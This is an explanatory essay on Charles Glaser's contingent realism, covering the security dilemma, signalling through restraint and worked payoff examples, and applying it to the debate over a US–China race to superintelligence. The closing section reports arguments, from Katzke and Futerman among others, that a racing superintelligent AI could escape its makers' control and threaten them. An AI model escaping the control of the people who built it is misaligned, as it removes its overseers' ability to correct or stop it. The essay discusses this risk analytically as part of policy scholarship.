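# Charles Glaser's contingent realism and the case for US–China AI restraint

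## Why Glaser thinks self-interested rivals can cooperate

Charles Glaser is an American political scientist at MIT's Security Studies Program who works on nuclear strategy, arms races and the theory of how great powers deal with one another. He is best known for arguing that rivals that do not trust each other will sometimes do better to limit their arms than to race, even if each cares only about its own safety and no outside power will protect either of them. He made the case in a 1994/95 article, "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help", called the position contingent realism, and expanded it in a 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*. Glaser was writing about armies, navies and nuclear missiles, but people who doubt that the United States must race China to advanced artificial intelligence now use much the same reasoning. Some of them cite him, while others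 arrived at it in other ways.

### Anarchy and the argument for competing

Realism is a family of theories that put power and security at the centre of relations between states. Its modern form, structural realism, comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which explains states' behaviour more by their situation than by the character of their leaders or regimes. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz answered critics who thought realism obsolete, and listed anarchy, self-help and power balancing as the concepts under attack.

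Anarchy here means that no international authority can enforce agreements or prevent the use of force, as Glaser explains in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, a short summary of his book. It does not mean chaos. Under anarchy, states rely on self-help, meaning that each state's security depends on its own choices because nobody else guarantees it.

Most structural realists go on to infer that rivals must compete. A state cannot be sure what its neighbour wants, and still less what the neighbour's next government will want. Weapons bought for defence can often be used to attack, and if the neighbour breaks an agreement, no court or police force will step in. So a prudent state arms, its neighbours do the same for the same reasons, and all of them end up armed and wary. Rosato (2026) still defends this inference in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always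 have this kind of fear and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

Glaser's 2003 paper *Structural Realism in a more complex world* contrasted the China policies that follow from two kinds of realism. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, think uncertainty pushes great powers to seek as much power as they can, and they recommended slowing China's economic growth and keeping its forces inferior. Defensive realists, including Glaser, think states that want security often do best with moderate policies, and they recommended holding back on national missile defence.

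Glaser accepts realism's premises and rejects only the inference that they lead to constant competition. He assumes anarchy and treats each state as a single rational actor, which he concedes "clearly is not accurate" but finds useful for isolating the international system's pressure on states. His theory mainly tells states what they ought to do, and they may do otherwise. In a 2011 critique titled *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer called it normative and not explanatory for this reason.

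### The security dilemma

Glaser built on "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma," a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The article begins with a story from Rousseau about hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter's first choice is to share the stag. His second is to chase a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to be left waiting alone. Similarly, for states deciding whether to arm, the best outcome is mutual disarmament and the worst is to be disarmed among armed rivals. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. All the hunters have the same first choice, but one who doubts the others should go for the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others doubt too.

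Jervis argues that cooperation is harder between states than in the stag hunt, for three reasons. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state content today may not be content in ten years. States also reach beyond their borders for supplies and buffer zones, which alarms others with a stake there. The third reason is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often lack such purely defensive options. Britain before the First World War needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers saw the danger in Germany's new fleet. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that Germany ran no matching risk, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer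 to Berlin". Ministers were slower to see that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

The severity of the security dilemma depends heavily on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted another state and was wrong. Jervis compares Britain after the Napoleonic Wars with Austria. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had revealed its plans. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's plans were plain, so it meddled early and often. Americans disagreed about the same kind of danger when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

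Two further variables set the strength of the dilemma. The first is the offence–defence balance, meaning how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack. Wide water favours the defender. So, in Glaser's view, do nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, because they let even a much poorer state threaten ruinous retaliation. The second is whether anyone can tell offensive from defensive weapons. A fortress cannot march on a neighbour's capital, but a tank division that guards a border can also cross it. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

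| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Offensive and defensive arms differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | Most dangerous: arming for safety threatens others, and striking first may pay | Aggression is possible, but an offensive buildup gives warning |
| **Defence is easier** | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe | Safest: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

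In his 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser drew on Jervis to argue that anarchy, the absence of a world authority, is the same in all four boxes, while the appeal of cooperating, the security a state can hope for and the probability of war all vary. If so, we cannot conclude from anarchy alone that competing is best.

### Cooperation as a form of self-help

Glaser's argument in the 1994/95 article starts from self-help, which means that nobody else will guarantee a state's security. That does not require the state to arm. A government that signs an arms-control treaty because the treaty makes it safer relies on its own judgement as much as one that builds missiles. In his 2003 restatement, Glaser listed the means a rational state should consider: building up forces and racing for an advantage, holding back to avoid setting off the security dilemma, and creating institutions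 that make holding back less risky.

Planners can overlook the option of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in a footnote, considered whether to build a railway toward Seistan, on the frontier of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build. It concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither side builds, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

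A state choosing between restraint and racing should weigh the risks of both. Racing is a gamble, although people usually focus on the danger that a rival will cheat on an agreement and treat racing as the cautious choice. The rival may turn out to be richer, quicker or luckier, in which case the state that refused an agreement for fear of falling behind falls behind anyway. Even a tie costs money and leaves the rival more frightened than before. Cheating is dangerous to the extent that it gives the cheater a lead the other side cannot make up in time. There is no general reason why that danger should be larger than the danger of losing an open race.

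Uncertainty about motives also creates risks either way. Restraint may give a greedy rival, one that would expand even if it were secure, an opportunity to do so. But a buildup makes a security seeker, which wants only to keep what it has, less secure and so more likely to arm, or to strike in a crisis. A government that always plans for a greedy rival reduces the first risk but increases the second. A state that is unsure of its rival's motives should weigh both risks, and which is worse depends on the case.

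Arming can still be rational, because not racing is sometimes more dangerous. In his 2004 article *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a buildup is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. He thinks states have got the answer badly wrong, and he names three races that he believes left the racer less secure than the available alternatives would have: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to put multiple warheads on missiles in the 1970s. The German and Japanese cases are easier to accept, since both ended in a war that the racer lost. The American case depends more on a judgement, which nobody can check, about what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had held back.

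Glaser thinks a state should care about its ability to carry out particular military missions, such as stopping an invasion or retaliating after a nuclear attack, whereas realists commonly measure power, the resources a country can turn into military force. He calls it "a grave mistake" to consider only power, because a weaker state can defend itself against a stronger one if it has an ocean in front of it or a nuclear force that can survive attack. If two rivals agree to limit the weapons that make invasion possible, each may be better able to defend its territory, even with fewer weapons. And a rich state gains very little from outspending its rival if the rival can still retaliate.

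A state's military policy also gives its rival evidence about its motives. A state that accepts limits a greedy state would refuse gives its rival some reason to think it is not greedy.

Glaser gives institutions a modest role, as tools that states use when it suits them, with no power of their own. They can supply information, reduce the harm that cheating does to its victim and give the parties a place to argue about what a treaty means. He adds that states should compare an institution with the best they could do without one, or they will overrate it.

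### The objection from relative gains

Realists distrust cooperation because of unequal gains as well as cheating. In his 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that scholars who were hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood why anarchy discourages states from cooperating. He thought a state must ask whether it gains from a deal and whether its partner gains more, because the partner may later become an enemy and use the larger gain to strengthen itself. On this view, a deal can be bad for a state even if both sides benefit and neither cheats.

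Glaser answers that the objection fits trade better than arms control. Extra wealth from a trade deal can buy weapons, so a lopsided deal may do harm later. An arms agreement yields security, and one rival's gain in security need not be the other's loss. A rival that wants only safety has less reason to arm or strike first once it is safer, which usually benefits the other state. Relative military strength matters, but a state already accounts for it when it asks whether it could still perform its missions under the agreement. If the terms would let the rival conquer it, the agreement lowers its security, and it should refuse for that reason. Making a further deduction for the rival's relative gains would count the same danger twice.

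This argument seems right for a treaty between states that want security, on a weapon with no other use. It is less convincing when the technology the treaty limits also makes a country richer, or when the treaty frees money that the rival can spend on other weapons. The worry about trade then applies again, and the state has to consider much more than the forces the treaty covers.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

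Glaser uses the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each side's safety depended on its ability to retaliate. If one side had built a defence good enough to blunt the other's retaliation, it would have threatened the other's deterrent, and the natural response would have been to build more missiles. By leaving their cities exposed, both governments protected their ability to retaliate and removed one motive for building more missiles.

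The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which Glaser cites as a good example of a body that clarifies terms and settles disputes over the parties' actions. He thought the United States should have made larger concessions to renegotiate the treaty before withdrawing in 2002, though he thought such agreements had become less essential after the Cold War.

The case is useful but imperfect evidence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the same negotiation to show that the Nixon administration was pursuing several purposes at once, so signing the treaty does not prove that either government reasoned as Glaser recommends. The treaty's end also bears out Jervis's warning about successors, since after thirty years an American government decided that it no longer wanted to be bound.

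### A worked example

An example with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale illustrates how an agreement can be better than racing. Suppose a state that races has a 0.3 probability of ending up behind its rival, which is worth 0 to it, and otherwise ends up level, which is worth 7. The expected value of racing is then 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 10, because each is at least as safe as in a level race and neither has paid for the weapons.

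The rival may cheat. If the state catches the cheating in time, both go back to racing, worth 4.9. If it misses the cheating, it falls behind, worth 0. Write *c* for the chance that the rival cheats and *d* for the share of cheating caught in time. The agreement is worth

10 × (1 − *c*) + *c* × *d* × 4.9

and this exceeds 4.9 whenever *c* is below 5.1 ÷ (10 − 4.9*d*).

If the state catches 80% of cheating in time, the limit is about 84%, so it should prefer the agreement even with a rival it thinks will probably cheat. If it catches none, the limit falls to 51%, which still allows for a good deal of distrust. If it catches everything, the worst the agreement can lead to is the race it would have run anyway.

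That last result generously assumes that a state which catches a rival cheating can rejoin the race on the same terms as before. In practice the cheater has a head start, and catching it in time may be the hardest part to get right. The example also treats the chance of cheating as fixed, although a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. And it leaves out the drawbacks of inspections, including the secrets that inspectors may see.

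The largest omission is any gain from winning. Suppose the state has a 0.3 chance of falling behind, a 0.3 chance of pulling ahead and a 0.4 chance of staying level. If pulling ahead is worth 12, the value of racing rises to 6.4, and the limits drop to about 74% with good detection and 36% with none. If pulling ahead is worth more than 24, racing is better than even an agreement that the rival is certain to keep. A state that only wants to keep what it has will seldom value victory that highly. A greedy state might, and so might a frightened one that believed winning would make it permanently safe.

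## How motives, military conditions and information decide between arming and restraint

The worked example relied on assumptions about how likely the rival was to cheat, how bad it would be to fall behind and how much a state would gain by pulling ahead, but a real government has to estimate these things. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser sorts what a government needs to know into three kinds of variable: its own motives, its material position, and its information about its rival's motives.

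### The three kinds of variable

The theory mainly distinguishes two types of state, security seekers and greedy states. A greedy state, like any other, weighs what it could lose and does not attack if it thinks the attack is likely to fail.

A state's material position combines its power with the offence–defence balance. In a 1998 article, Glaser and the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann defined this balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If this ratio is 3, a state can defend itself against a rival that spends up to three times as much, so two states with similar budgets can both be safe. If the ratio is 0.5, a state is safe only if it spends more than twice as much as its rival. Two states cannot both do that, so at least one will be insecure, however peaceful they are.

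Information covers what a state believes about its rival's motives and what the rival believes about the state's. A government is usually unsure of its rival's motives, but it seldom knows nothing about them. In the university magazine GW Research (2011), Glaser pointed out that Washington worries much more about the prospect of an Iranian bomb than about the nuclear arsenal Britain already has.

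Glaser argued in 2003 that beliefs about motives belong in structural realism because the theory already needs uncertainty about motives to explain why security seekers compete. If every state wanted only security and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to arm against the others. He also used these beliefs to explain why Western Europe did not form an alliance against the United States after the Cold War. American power was overwhelming, but European governments were confident that the United States would not turn it on them. China was less confident, and it built up its own forces. The other explanation is that balancing against so strong a country was hopeless. Glaser accepted that this mattered, but he thought a more united Europe would have had the resources if it had been frightened enough.

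### Which policy each combination favours

For a state that wants only security, the main cases look roughly like this:

| | Rival probably wants only security | Rival is probably greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Restraint and arms limits | Enough forces to stop or deter an attack, without seeking superiority |
| **Attack is easier** | Limits on offensive forces if cheating would show in time; otherwise perhaps arming | Arming, and sometimes war |

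When defence is easier, a mistake about the rival does less harm. A state can try restraint with a rival that is probably peaceful and still recover if it guessed wrong. Even against a greedy rival, it does not have to match everything the rival builds, and it can sign agreements that protect its ability to defend itself.

The choice between restraint and arming is much harder when attack is easier and the rival is probably, but not certainly, peaceful, because both options are then risky. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is simply to deter it. For an insecure state, he writes, "the solution is not so simple", because measures that deter a greedy state can make an insecure one more dangerous.

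If attack is easier than defence and the rival is probably greedy, the theory favours competition. Glaser wrote in GW Research that under some conditions "competition and even war will be a security-seeker's best strategy". Wikipedia's article *Arms race* lists three situations in which he thinks a security seeker may do best to race. The first is when offence has the advantage. The second is when the state is declining relative to a rising rival and would have to compete later from a weaker position if it waited. The third is when a new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which the state was ahead. Britain faced this third situation after 1906, when its own new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, outclassed every older one. Britain had led in the older ships and had to build more of the new ones to keep its lead.

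Two people can accept all of this and still recommend opposite policies. Cold War hawks thought the Soviet Union was set on expansion, and wanted forces that would deter it. Doves thought it was mostly afraid, and wanted policies that would reassure it. On Glaser's account, they disagreed about information, and each side's policy made sense given what it believed.

A country can also fall in different parts of the table for different missions. In 2011 Glaser thought that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons gave both the United States and China a large defensive advantage, so each could protect its vital interests as China grew. Taiwan was the exception. China gives top priority to bringing the island under its rule and sees American efforts to protect it as a threat, and Glaser thought the United States might have to reconsider its policy there. He also took comfort from the fairly good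 relations between the two governments, but political relations can change much faster than geography, and ten years later he was writing about the sources of "deepening" competition between them.

A greedy state will compete if it expects to win, but it may accept limits if defence is strong enough to leave it little hope of conquest. That helps keep the peace, but it makes motives harder to read, because the greedy state then behaves like a security seeker.

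Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. If that is right, the bottom row of the table describes a tendency with exceptions, and a government would need to know more than whether the balance favours offence or defence before deciding that its situation was dangerous.

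### How restraint can reveal motives

A state's military policy can change the information a rival has about its motives. A rival learns almost nothing when a state says "we are peaceful", since a greedy state would say it too. A costly signal is an action that a state with other motives would be unwilling to copy.

Accepting arms limits can signal that a state seeks security rather than conquest. A treaty that prevents both sides from building an invasion force denies a greedy state what it wants, while a security seeker gives up very little. A state can also choose forces that are good for defence and poor for attack, such as fortifications instead of tanks, but this is informative only if its rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Unilateral restraint, in which a state builds less than it could without asking for anything in return, can be a stronger signal because the state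 takes a risk by doing so. Restraint in reply to a rival's restraint is also informative, and less risky.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a rival should learn. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is a security seeker. It proposes a limit that it expects security seekers to accept 80% of the time and greedy states 20% of the time. If the rival accepts, the probability that it is a security seeker becomes

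(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the rival refuses, the same calculation gives 0.2. But if greedy states also accept 80% of the time, acceptance leaves the probability at 0.5, and the government learns nothing. How much the government learns depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates.

That change can be enough to reverse a policy. In one version of the earlier worked example, a state that stands to gain from winning and cannot catch any cheating should sign only if the chance of cheating is below about 36%. If greedy rivals always cheat and security seekers never do, the rival's acceptance of the limit lowers that chance from 50% to 20%. The state should then sign instead of racing, even though it is still far from certain about its rival.

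The effect of acceptance also depends on the government's prior belief. A government that initially saw a 10% chance that its rival was a security seeker would move to about 31% after the same acceptance, which might not change its policy. A second signal of the same strength would raise that to 64%, but only if the two signals were independent. They may not be, because a greedy state that accepts one treaty to lull its rival has the same reason to accept the next. If such deception raises the chance that a greedy state accepts from 20% to 60%, acceptance raises a 50% prior only to about 57%.

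The end of the Cold War, which Glaser's book also analyses, provides an example. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his country's forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so a leader who was planning one would have had reason to keep them there. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and even a greedy government might have wanted to save money. Anyone who took that explanation seriously should have thought greedy states more likely to make the same cuts, and so learned less about Soviet motives from them.

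A state also has to be able to signal its motives without endangering itself. When attack is easy, a unilateral arms cut large enough to convince a rival may leave the state open to conquest, while a safe cut may be too small to be convincing. When defence is easy and offensive weapons look different from defensive ones, a security seeker can give up its offensive weapons and stay safe. Security seekers therefore often find it hardest to prove their motives when attack is easy, which is when both sides most need reassurance. The practical answer is usually to start with a small step and go further if the rival reciprocates.

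### Rational and suboptimal arms races

All this describes what a government should do, but it may act differently because it misreads its rival or because a powerful group at home profits from the weapons.

Glaser used this gap in "When Are Arms Races Dangerous?" to sort arms races into two kinds. If a state's international situation requires a buildup, arming is its best policy even if it provokes a war, because the danger comes from the situation. If the situation does not require a buildup, arming makes the state less safe. Glaser calls this second kind of arming suboptimal, and he thinks such races make war unnecessarily likely. The distinction helps with an old argument over whether arms races cause wars, because even if races often come before wars, that does not show that the racers would have been safer if they had held back.

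Glaser counts Germany's naval race with Britain as a case of suboptimal arming. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet, although its most serious military problem was on land, between France and Russia. The fleet threatened Britain, which had the money and shipyards to stay ahead. Britain built more ships and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Germany ended up with an inferior fleet and a worse diplomatic position. The obvious alternative was to leave Britain its lead at sea and spend more of the money on the army.

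Whether building the fleet made sense depends partly on what Germany wanted. A government that cared about its security in Europe had little use for the fleet, while one that wanted a world empire at Britain's expense had a better reason to gamble on it. Even then, the gamble looks poor because Britain could easily outbuild Germany. A state can make the best choice available and still lose, so the decision has to be judged by what its leaders could have known when they made it.

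Scholars disagree about more recent cases. The political scientist Brendan Green has argued that much of the Cold War's nuclear competition was rational. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a set of reviews of Green's book, several scholars, including Glaser, questioned this and asked whether a nuclear advantage matters once both sides have large forces. If it matters little, most of the later buildup was wasteful or even harmful. The theory alone does not settle that question, because someone still has to judge what the extra weapons could do.

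### Mearsheimer's objections

Mearsheimer devoted most of his 2011 critique to two practical problems, and accepted Glaser's account of how states have behaved for the sake of argument. Glaser replied in the same issue of *Security Studies* with "Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily" (RTIP is the initials of his book). Glaser's earlier and later work also at least partly answers each objection.

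Mearsheimer's first complaint is that great powers have so often ignored this kind of advice that reckless behaviour is probably "deeply wired into the international system". For the theory to matter, policymakers around the world would have to start thinking differently and keep doing so, and Glaser does not explain how that would happen. Mearsheimer compares him unfavourably with two other defensive realists, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, who add an account of domestic politics to their realism. Snyder, for example, thinks that states run by coalitions of interest groups trading favours are especially prone to foolish expansion, while democracies do better. So Snyder can at least say what might make states wiser. (Mearsheimer himself doubts that states are so foolish. Where defensive realists see recklessness, he often sees calculation.)

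In his 2003 paper, Glaser had already said that when states act irrationally, realism needs a second theory to explain their mistakes. He thought a theory of misperception could explain why leaders misread their situation, while realism could explain how they dealt with one another given what they believed. This fairly answers the charge that his theory cannot explain behaviour, since it was not meant to do that alone. A government can also use the theory as advice even if other governments ignore it. But Mearsheimer's objection still holds on one point, because the theory does not explain how to get that advice accepted.

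His other practical objection is more serious because it questions whether the advice is good. Glaser explains how a state should act when it faces a rational adversary, but the first state to adopt his theory would face states that, by his own account, are often reckless. Such states are harder to deter because they may start wars that a sensible government would see it could not win. Allies might help, but they may arrive late, leave the fighting to others or act foolishly themselves. Even a coalition that eventually wins will have fought a destructive war.

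Mearsheimer concludes that the first adopter is safest if it is much stronger than anyone else, so it should take risks to gain power and seriously consider preventive war against a rising state that might one day try to dominate the system. Rational states would then keep competing, for reasons Glaser would have to respect. Mearsheimer admits that this would probably make reckless states feel more threatened and become more aggressive.

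Glaser's own variables provide a partial answer to this objection. For planning purposes, a rival that might attack out of foolishness is much like one that might attack out of greed, and under the theory, a state should already arm more as that danger grows. How much more depends on the offence–defence balance. A state behind a wide ocean can stop an invasion without military superiority, whether or not the attack is foolish. Preventive war is also a very poor way to deal with a reckless state that already has nuclear weapons. The objection is stronger where safety depends on the threat of retaliation, because the threat works only if the rival's leaders understand it and care about the result. Nuclear deterrence is Glaser's main reason for thinking that great powers today can be secure, so this part of the objection remains.

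Mearsheimer also rejects two of the ideas on which the theory rests, though he does not argue the point in this article. One is the offence–defence balance, which he does not think is a useful concept. There are good reasons to doubt it, since most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, and many European generals badly overrated the attack before 1914. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition helps by narrowing the question to what a particular attack would cost against a particular defender. Military planners regularly try to answer such questions. They can still be wrong, especially about weapons that nobody has used in war, so the balance gives the least guidance when a technology is new.

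The last disagreement is over whether states can signal their intentions in meaningful ways. Mearsheimer does not believe they can, and Rosato (2021) defends a similar view at length in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. He argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, because the information they would need is extraordinarily hard to get. He applies this even to supposedly trusting pairs, such as Britain and the United States around 1900. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) had already responded to an earlier article of his in *Correspondence*, an exchange on whether great powers can discern each other's intentions.

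Glaser's theory does not require states to be confident about a rival's motives, though Rosato may be right that such confidence is rare. In the Bayes example, a one-in-five chance of facing a greedy rival was low enough to make an agreement the better choice. To defeat the theory, a critic would have to show that greedy states accept limits about as often as security seekers do, or that the change in belief is nearly always too small to affect policy. That will be true of only some limits. Rosato's pessimism is more justified over longer periods, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that expects to depend on an agreement for many years therefore needs enough military protection to survive a change of government on the other side.

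## How this reasoning is used against racing China to advanced AI

Supporters of an AI race with China think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will soon be able to defeat even the nuclear forces that now keep great powers safe from one another. They think the side that falls behind would then have no such protection, so whoever builds superintelligence first could dictate terms to everyone else.

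### The case for racing

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his prediction that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". From there the argument is short. A government cannot leave its survival in a rival's hands, and China may build superintelligence whatever the United States does, so the United States must build it first. Aschenbrenner also fears for democracy. "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," he writes, in a line that Mark Brakel quotes in an essay arguing for cooperation instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Many people expect superintelligence to follow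 soon after it.)

Aschenbrenner argues to people who worry more about losing control of AI than about China that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to do safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Without that lead, the country would risk falling behind its rival if it slowed down.

Glaser's theory gives this argument some support. If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, superintelligence would favour offence and make existing weapons obsolete, which are two of Glaser's conditions for racing.

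In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The current National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power", as quoted in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both US parties broadly agree that the country must not lose the race, and accept regulation only if it does not slow the country down.

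American policy is less focused on winning a race to superintelligence than this language suggests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but also note that his administration let Nvidia ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on winning that race would probably have blocked the shipments. Katzke and Futerman object only to a rush to build superintelligence, and Washington seems to want a broad lead in AI, which does not have to include one.

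### Glaser's views on China and AI

Glaser's own writing on China is about Taiwan, alliances and nuclear weapons. He sees Taiwan as the main danger, as he did in 2011. In a 2015 article, "A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?", he explored a deal in which the United States would stop promising to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a lasting American military role in East Asia.

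In *Retrench, Defend, Compete*, Glaser (2025) again recommends ending the US commitment to Taiwan. According to CISAC's *Book Talk* (2026), a summary from a Stanford research centre, he would also strengthen the alliances with Japan and South Korea and drop "unnecessarily provocative" nuclear and conventional weapons policies. He still expects the United States and China to compete. According to the Quincy Institute's *Book Talk*, he thinks trying to dominate Asia would leave the United States less able to compete in the long run.

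Glaser appears to have written nothing about a race to superintelligence. The closest his book comes is a chapter on whether the United States should seek a damage-limitation capability, the ability to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the harm from retaliation. AI that could find China's submarines and mobile missiles might provide that ability. But this connection is an inference from his work, and he should not be counted on either side of the AI debate.

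The AI papers whose reasoning is most like Glaser's do not cite him. Katzke and Futerman take their defensive realism from a 1999 article by Jervis, and their trust dilemma from his 1978 article on the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues draw on other scholars of war, such as James Fearon and Dale Copeland. These writers share a way of reasoning with Glaser, who also got much of it from Jervis.

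Defensive realists do not always favor slowing AI, either. In the CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use defensive realism to defend restraint, by which they mean fewer military commitments abroad. At home, they would loosen regulation so that American AI companies could grow faster. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI as an existential threat, because they think nuclear deterrence protects the United States. If they are right about deterrence, the United States has much less reason to race for superintelligence and less need for a treaty to prevent a race.

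### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who favor racing, and try to show that these assumptions count against it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require a very quick jump in military capability, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. The new system would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The second assumption is that states are fairly rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. They argue from these assumptions that racing risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power.

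If China believed that an American project was about to cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to stop the project by force. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, and gamble that the United States would not reply with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and they think each spoils the case for racing:

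- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and huge data centres are hard to hide.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

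The first of these replies is incomplete, because an American government might race while China did not yet understand, hoping to finish before it came to understand. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack is likely under present conditions. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

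The argument about loss of control is stronger. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. To leave rivals no time to respond, AI would have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research, and safety methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable successor. A race would also draw people and money away from safety work. Winning the race therefore might not make the United States safe, though this doesn't prove that building superintelligence is more dangerous than letting China build it first.

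Even if the United States kept control of its AI, a handful of officials or executives would command a system that could overpower everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, and that a fast, secret project would leave little room for democratic oversight. This is a problem for anyone who wants to race in order to defend democracy. But the argument goes beyond Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions, because defensive realism treats the state as a single actor that wants to survive, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. The people who would gain the power, in Washington or Beijing, might not see its concentration as a drawback at all.

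### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Restraint is stable only if these dangers make each government prefer mutual restraint to winning. The table shows invented payoffs for one state. Higher numbers are better, and "holding back" means not developing superintelligence.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds.

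Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone better than mutual restraint. Holding back is then worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 2, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Both sides race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust will not solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing.

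Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that its dangers reduce the trust that restraint requires. If the dangers lower the value of racing alone in the original table from 3 to 2, and of mutual racing from 2 to 1, the required probability falls from two-thirds to one-third. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, it is one-ninth.

But they conclude too easily that the two countries face a trust dilemma. They write that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer mutual restraint, but a state that valued victory highly enough might accept that chance. In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it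 will build. The example leaves out war. If racing also carried more than about an 11% chance of an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to be confident which choice is safer.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, work out when each game applies. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has accelerated. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

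(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If the shared cost exceeds that gain, the situation becomes a coordination game like the trust dilemma. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, so mutual caution can be stable only if the shared cost exceeds 16. If accelerating made victory nearly certain, with *x* at 0.05, the shared cost would have to exceed 36.

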